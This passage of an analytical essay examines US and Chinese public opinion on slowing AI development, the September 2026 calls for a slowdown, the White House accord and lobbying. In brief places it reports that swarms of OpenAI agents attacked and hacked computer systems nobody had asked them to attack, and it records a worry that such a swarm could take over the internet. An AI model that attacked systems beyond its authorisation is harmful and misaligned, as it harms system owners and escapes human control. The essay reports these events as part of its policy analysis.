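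Politico's respondents were split roughly evenly on slowing down AI development while China carries on. A joint halt would remove that drawback if both sides complied. Someone willing to slow down alone should be at least as willing if China slows down too, so support for a joint slowdown is plausibly at least as high, except among people who object to international agreements in principle. But a complete halt is a bigger step than a slowdown, and people who expect China to cheat may see little difference between a joint halt and an American one.

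Americans showed a similar willingness to give something up together with other countries when YouGov's May 2026 survey asked which countries should be allowed to have nuclear weapons. Forty-four percent said none of the countries listed, which included the United States, while 31% would allow the United States to have them and 11% would allow China. But the question described an ideal world and gave no way of reaching it. The 1982 poll suggests that many of the 44% would change their answer if other countries might secretly keep their weapons.

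The same approach could separate objections to an AI halt. Pollsters could ask one randomly chosen group about a halt by the United States alone, a second about a halt that China also promises to observe, and a third about a halt with inspections in both countries. Comparing the first two groups would show how much Chinese participation affects support, and comparing the last two would show how much inspections affect it.

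### Cooperation as seen from China

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* found that 90% of people surveyed in China between April and June 2025 wanted their country to play an active role in world affairs, compared with 60% of Americans surveyed in July. In the CISS survey later that year, 88% supported continuing or expanding China's participation in globalisation, and deepening international scientific research was one of the most popular ways to do so.

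Wanting one's country to play an active role does not necessarily mean wanting it to accept limits. In the Chicago Council's Chinese survey, 41% wanted China to dominate world leadership, and these respondents may support international rules mainly because China would write them. CISS respondents also expected their country's ability to set international rules to grow over the next decade.

Chinese attitudes to cooperation with the United States are more cautious. Broomby reports that 61% of Chinese respondents wanted a balanced approach, cooperating in a friendly way or limiting American power as appropriate. CISS asked respondents how much room for cooperation they saw in different fields. Trade scored highest, at 3.31 out of 5, followed by exchanges between people, international security and technological innovation. Climate change and public health scored lower, and regional conflicts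 lowest. The survey did not list AI separately, but respondents saw more room for cooperation on security and technology, the two fields closest to it, than on climate change and public health, which are usually considered easier to work on together. These scores measure what people thought possible, which may differ from what they wanted.

Many Chinese respondents distrust American motives much as Americans distrust Chinese ones. In the CISS survey, which allowed more than one answer, 79% said the United States wanted to contain China's rise, while only 15% said it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity and 13% said it hoped for healthy competition. Eighty-five percent supported countermeasures when the United States raised tariffs. If people also want to respond in kind on AI, Chinese support for an agreement would depend on American compliance. Inspections might then help win public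 support in both countries.

Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities also distinguished cooperation from a pause. Of those surveyed, 61% doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, but 35% supported a worldwide pause, so at least 26% had this doubt without supporting a pause. They may have had shared standards or joint research in mind. The pause question didn't mention inspections or American compliance, so it is unclear whether they would have supported a pause on better terms.

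Supporting global AI rules is also different from supporting the Chinese government's proposals. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and Xi has called for an international system centred on the United Nations. Broomby quotes Ja Ian Chong, a political scientist in Singapore, who argues that China's actions on international cooperation have lagged behind its words. A Chinese respondent who approves of "global AI governance" might want the organisation Li proposed, a larger role for the United Nations, or a binding limit that applies to China as well. Some may recognise official policy and give what they take to be the standard answer.

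To separate these views, a survey could describe the same proposal to everyone but randomly attribute it to China, the United States or the United Nations. If support were much lower when the proposal was not attributed to China, people were mainly endorsing their government. Specifying who would enforce the rules would also help, because Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment slightly preferred national to international regulation. They may welcome talks with other countries but want their own government to decide what happens inside China.

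## Whether the public, officials or companies drive the race

Most Americans prefer safety rules to speed, but in 2025 and 2026 their federal government promoted fast AI development and left safety largely to the companies. Three accounts could explain this. In the demand account, officials race because the public wants them to. In the permission account, people would rather be careful, but so few vote based on the issue that officials are free to race. In the defiance account, officials and companies know that people object and work to keep those objections from changing policy.

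| Account | Timing | Direction of policy | If opinion turns more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Popular support for racing comes first | Policy matches what majorities choose | Policy slows down |
| Permission | Policy can come before most people have a view | Policy can differ from majority opinion where few voters are watching | Little changes until AI starts to decide votes, and then officials give way |
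| Defiance | Policy comes first, and efforts to block rules grow with opposition | Policy differs from majority opinion even where voters are watching | Officials and companies hold their course, make token concessions or move decisions out of voters' reach |

While few voters care about AI, the permission and defiance accounts both predict racing despite a cautious majority. Their predictions differ only where people do care. Different accounts may also be right about different decisions.

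### Which came first

American leaders were citing competition with China before most people had thought about AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, photographed in April 2018, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In February 2019, President Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

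Export controls slow a rival down without requiring less caution at home. Trump made a clearer move towards racing in January 2025, when he revoked Biden's main order on AI safety and signed a new one on removing barriers to American leadership. According to *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies, the plan his administration released that July encouraged innovation by removing regulations and took states' AI policies into account when allocating funds. The plan also included some safety measures, such as support for testing AI systems and protecting against biological threats.

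The 2024 election is weak evidence of what people wanted for AI, because AI was a top issue for very few voters even in 2026. Its timing is still one good argument for the view that public demand drives the race, since the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI before voters elected Trump.

A subtler version of the demand account doesn't require the public to support racing already. In *Dynamic Representation* (1995), James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson argued that politicians act on where they expect opinion to go. An official might ignore today's polls for fear that voters will be furious if China takes the lead. Republicans faced similar blame in the 1960 presidential campaign, when John F. Kennedy attacked them over a supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. However, voters could be just as furious about an AI disaster. Fear of blame leads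 to racing only if officials expect more blame for losing a lead than for causing an accident, and polls give them little reason to expect that.

### Whether policy matches preferences

Lundgren and Tallberg compared the public preferences they measured in seven countries with the approaches of the major powers. They concluded that the American approach, which emphasises innovation, market-led governance and national flexibility, was the least consistent with those preferences, including those of Americans.

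In the experiment, Americans liked the combination of innovation, technology firms and national rules least, while the combination of innovation, government and national rules was almost the most popular in China. If these combinations fairly describe the two governments' approaches, policy is close to public preferences in China and far from them in the United States.

Lundgren and Tallberg are more critical of China, whose model they consider out of line with citizens' preferences on whether rules should be national or international. The model does differ from the average preference across the seven countries, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

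Public demand therefore doesn't explain the race in the United States, because policy there goes against public opinion. It could still explain the race in China, though a match between policy and opinion doesn't show which one produced the other.

### The call to slow down

Events in September 2026 were a harder test of the three accounts, because some of the people running the race asked to slow it down. Early that month the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly.

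Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had become good enough at building the next generation of AI that progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei's plan, which did not call for companies to stop training models, had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

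Musk said he agreed. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards and said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law before acting.

In response the next day, Trump accepted that there could be guardrails but said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). By September 26 his tone had hardened. He said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), which first appeared on Al Jazeera. Asked about cooperating with China, he said a country in the lead should not open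 up its technology.

Amodei and Trump disagree less about China than this exchange suggests. Amodei also wants to keep the American lead and restrict exports to China, and argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. They disagree about how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. A country that is a year ahead can delay by six months on its own and still be ahead, so Trump's claim to be leading "by a lot" makes a short delay look safer. His claim supports racing only if the winner takes everything, because then even a small risk of losing first place would be unacceptable.

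ABC News reports that Amodei also thought the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought a shared system for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported before Xi's visit that each government saw the other as the problem.

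### What the government did

On September 29, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

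The accord resembles the first step of Amodei's plan but leaves out the limits on speed. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The executive order unveiled with the accord told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

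That same day, Trump said that governing AI together with Xi would hurt American AI companies, although the heads of three of those companies had just backed a plan that included coordination with China (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) found that analysts still expected competition to hinder efforts to manage a risk both countries share.

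A change in public opinion can't explain the timing of the accord, because the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast had hardly changed since February. The security incidents and the companies' own appeals are more likely causes. Opinion doesn't explain the accord's content either, since most Americans, including most Republicans, wanted safety put first, and a large majority supported requiring companies to meet independent standards.

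Statements by congressional leaders offer some support for the permission account. AsiaOne reports that Johnson, the Republican Speaker, wanted "some guardrails" and one big meeting with industry leaders, while Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted "decisive action now" to slow development. Neither said what Congress should do. Politicians who expected to lose votes over AI would probably have been more specific so close to an election.

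### Why a company might race and ask for a slowdown

The September debate doesn't fit the picture of a cautious public facing an industry that wants to race, but it doesn't show that the companies had stopped racing either. On the day of the accord, Basu reports, OpenAI unveiled products designed to make AI more independent. During the presentation, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

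An invented game illustrates how a company could sincerely want a slowdown and still race. Two companies each decide whether to slow down. Each number is the value of an outcome to the first company, and the second company's values are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

A company gains one point by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by both slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Amodei warns of something similar in his essay, a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice, so both companies have reason to ask for one.

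A less flattering reading is that the leading company gains most from a slowdown, because a rule that slows all companies equally helps keep the leader in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for everyone to slow down. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry police itself, and one can share that objection without doubting Amodei's sincerity.

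The limits a company accepts before its rivals have to are better evidence of its motives than its statements. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves AI, and again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also adopted its own limits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, reports that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's proposed law would set the first wait at 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic accepted about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it wanted for everyone. This is roughly what the game predicts, since a company in it accepts some caution alone and much more if rivals have to match it. But the six-week delay is a real setback, and a company interested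 only in its lead would have had little reason to accept it.

Companies also have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that build AI, so it earns more when all of them build faster. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reports that Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were advising Trump, who favoured unrestricted development to outpace China. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) also describes a split in the industry over the proposed slowdown. The defiance account is therefore too simple when it treats the companies as one actor. In September 2026 the firmest resistance to slowing down came from the president and some of his advisers.

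### What elites think

If influential people cared less about safety than everyone else, policy could drift towards racing without any lobbying. The seven-country experiment gives this idea some support. Lundgren and Tallberg found that elites, whom they defined as highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other people did. But these elites still preferred safety, and they were more supportive than other people of having the government write the rules instead of technology firms, so they would not choose the American approach.

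Lundgren and Tallberg say their result is consistent with Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups barely differed on regulation, with 56% of experts and 58% of the public worrying more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far. Pew's survey therefore only partly matches the seven-country study, because its experts differed from the public much more in their optimism than in their support for regulation.

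Experts' confidence in AI companies seems to vary with where they work. In Pew's survey, 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. People who are optimistic about companies may choose to work for them, or working there may make people more optimistic. Either way, a government advised mainly by companies will hear a more optimistic view than one that also asks academics.

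Neither study surveyed people who make policy. The closest evidence comes from two surveys of local American officials, which Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues ran in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). A majority supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republican support rose to a majority between the first survey, before ChatGPT's release, and the second, after it. Many officials said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials have no say over export controls or federal safety law, so their views may differ from those of officials in Washington.

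Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that researchers exaggerate the differences between the two groups. Many of the differences arise from demographics, such as elites being older and more educated. Differences in personal opinion are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between American policy and what the cautious majority wants, and officials' incentives probably matter more.

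### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies have often cited competition with China to support specific requests. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted material. It said the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to such data and American ones did not. This national security argument could still be right, but granting the request would also save OpenAI money, which is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain.

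In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill. The group said that state laws like his would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership.

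When the group attacked Bores in early 2026, its advertisements focused on the work that his former employer, Palantir, had done for the immigration authorities. Political groups advertise what they think will move voters, so this choice suggests that the group did not expect a call for faster AI to win votes. This is more evidence against the demand account, and it fits both of the others.

By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's president was funding opponents of regulation, but by September the company's chief executive was welcoming federal safety standards.

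Money and appeals to competition with China do not always sway Congress. In the summer of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz and several technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws, partly to help the country compete with China. On July 1, the Senate removed the measure from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Trump issued an executive order challenging state laws in December 2025, and the White House proposed a national framework. According to a machine-written summary, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, the framework would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It was still a proposal in July 2026.

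This sequence is the best American evidence for the defiance account, which predicts that officials who lose in one place will move the decision elsewhere. Another explanation is that a company operating in 50 states has a legitimate interest in one set of rules. A national law could serve that interest and still be as strict as the strictest state law. That interest makes it harder to justify a framework that overrides state rules and creates no regulator to replace them.

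### How often majorities get what they want

The gap between opinion and policy on AI would be more surprising if American policy usually followed majority opinion. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined how often it does, using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile, and identified which side the major interest groups took. They then recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

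The wishes of middle-income people alone predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64 in a model where each factor ran from 0 to 1. That coefficient fell to 0.03 once the model also included affluent people (0.76) and interest groups (0.56). Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary citizens have almost no independent influence. In this view, majorities get what they want mostly when the affluent happen to agree with them.

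Critics argue that the data can't support that conclusion. Middle-income and affluent people gave similar answers (the correlation was about 0.78), so only a few cases can show whose opinion mattered. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir argued that under these conditions the method greatly underestimates the influence of the middle class. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found only 185 cases where majorities of the two groups wanted different things, and the affluent won 53% of them. The count leaves out issues that no survey asked about.

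The dispute over income matters less for AI than it first seems, because high-status people in the seven-country experiment also preferred safety. Gilens and Page's finding that the American system resists change is more useful here, and the critics do not dispute it. Even when 80% of the public wanted a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. The lack of a federal law to match 80% support for AI safety rules is therefore ordinary in American politics and can be explained without a hidden industry campaign.

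The difficulty of passing federal laws favours whoever is content with the current ones. Companies can train larger models without a new law, but people who want mandatory safety tests have to get a law through both houses of Congress and past the president. In the fight over state laws, however, the companies were the ones who needed Congress to act, and they lost.

### Why low salience leaves officials free

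Public opinion on AI matters more to a politician when more voters choose a candidate because of it. As a rough calculation, suppose 2% of voters choose entirely on AI, 80% of them want safety, and they would otherwise have split evenly. The candidate who favours speed then gets 0.4% of the total vote from this group instead of 1%, and the opponent gets 1.6% instead of 1%. The margin moves by 1.2 points, which matters only in a close election. If 10% of voters chose on AI, the margin would move by 6 points, enough to decide many elections.

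Research on other issues finds a similar pattern. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies across the American states and found that the law matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on prominent issues. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that prominence matters because politicians rely on companies for expertise when the public isn't watching, and companies then usually get the rules they want. Once an issue becomes prominent, politicians have more to gain from siding with voters.

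Officials may also not know what the public thinks. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior congressional staff to estimate support for several policies among their own constituents. The estimates were often far off, and staff who had more contact with business groups than with other organisations made larger errors. None of the questions concerned AI, but if the same is true there, some officials may believe that voters want a race because the people they talk to want one.

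### Local votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters could directly decide an AI issue they cared about. They sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

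A ballot measure removes the usual gap between opinion and policy because the voters' decision takes effect without politicians' agreement. AsiaOne reported in September that both Republicans and Democrats were also distancing themselves from data centers, even as Trump continued to support them. As the permission account predicts, many politicians stopped supporting data centers once doing so could lose them votes. Trump, who was not on the ballot, behaved more as the defiance account predicts.

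These towns were not a fair sample of the country, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. If developers build elsewhere, such votes don't slow the race. But frontier AI needs enormous computing power, so local opinion could slow its development if enough places refuse, even though hardly anyone was voting on AI safety.

### How far Chinese leaders respond to the public

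Chinese leaders do not have to win competitive elections, but they still have reasons to avoid public anger. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with a welfare benefit to 2,103 county governments, varying the wording at random. About a third of the counties answered a plain request. The rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when the writer threatened to organise a protest or complain to higher officials, but writers who described themselves as loyal Party members did not get clearly better results. Chinese officials, like American ones, apparently pay more attention to people who can cause them trouble.

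At least one Chinese rule on AI grew out of public anger. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to speed and run red lights, and the article caused an outcry. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 required companies that use algorithms to set workers' schedules and pay to protect those workers' rights. The complaint was about how companies treated workers, so the government could respond without giving up any national goal.

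Evidence of the public's influence over bigger decisions is harder to interpret. The Chinese government abandoned its strict COVID-19 controls in December 2022, within weeks of protests in several cities. By then the virus was spreading despite the controls and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have sped up a decision the leadership would have made anyway. No comparable protests have challenged the government's commitment to AI.

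### Whether nationalism ties their hands

Fear of a nationalist backlash could push Chinese leaders to race even if most people have no strong views about AI. Many Chinese people believe that the United States wants to contain their country, so they might see an agreement to slow down as surrender.

In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss shows that the Chinese government can control much of this pressure. It allowed large anti-American protests in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. Weiss argues that leaders allow protests when they want to show foreigners that they can't back down, and stop them when they want room to compromise. Allowing protests is risky because the crowd may turn on its own government.

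In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston studied more directly how backing down affects leaders' public approval. Their survey experiment described a territorial crisis to Chinese respondents. Leaders who backed down lost some approval, but less if, for example, they accepted mediation by the United Nations or appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation. An agreement on AI might be easier to defend at home on similar terms, especially since Xi already supports a role for the United Nations. But people may see a technology race differently from a territorial dispute, and nobody appears to have run the experiment on AI.

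### Approval of AI as a cause of Chinese policy

There is no sign that popular pressure led to China's plan to lead the world in AI. Public demand may seem a more plausible driver there than in the United States, because most Chinese people like AI and their government promotes it. But China's cabinet announced in July 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Ipsos survey that found widespread optimism about AI came five years later, though people may already have been enthusiastic in 2017.

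The influence could also run the other way, from state media and schools to the public. Or decades of fast growth could have convinced leaders and citizens separately that new technology is beneficial. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish these possibilities.

People can approve of AI without wanting a race, and Chinese respondents split almost evenly when they had to choose between safety and innovation. That split leaves the government free to prioritize either one, so the Chinese public is better described as permitting a race than as demanding one.

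The defiance account is the hardest to test in China. It predicts what leaders would do if the public turned against fast AI development, and the government can hide such a change. Censors can remove criticism, and nobody can put a data center to a local vote. Researchers could still compare how often local governments cancel AI projects and other industrial projects after residents make similar complaints about ordinary problems such as noise or electricity use. If local governments canceled AI projects less often, that would suggest the national goal takes priority over public wishes.
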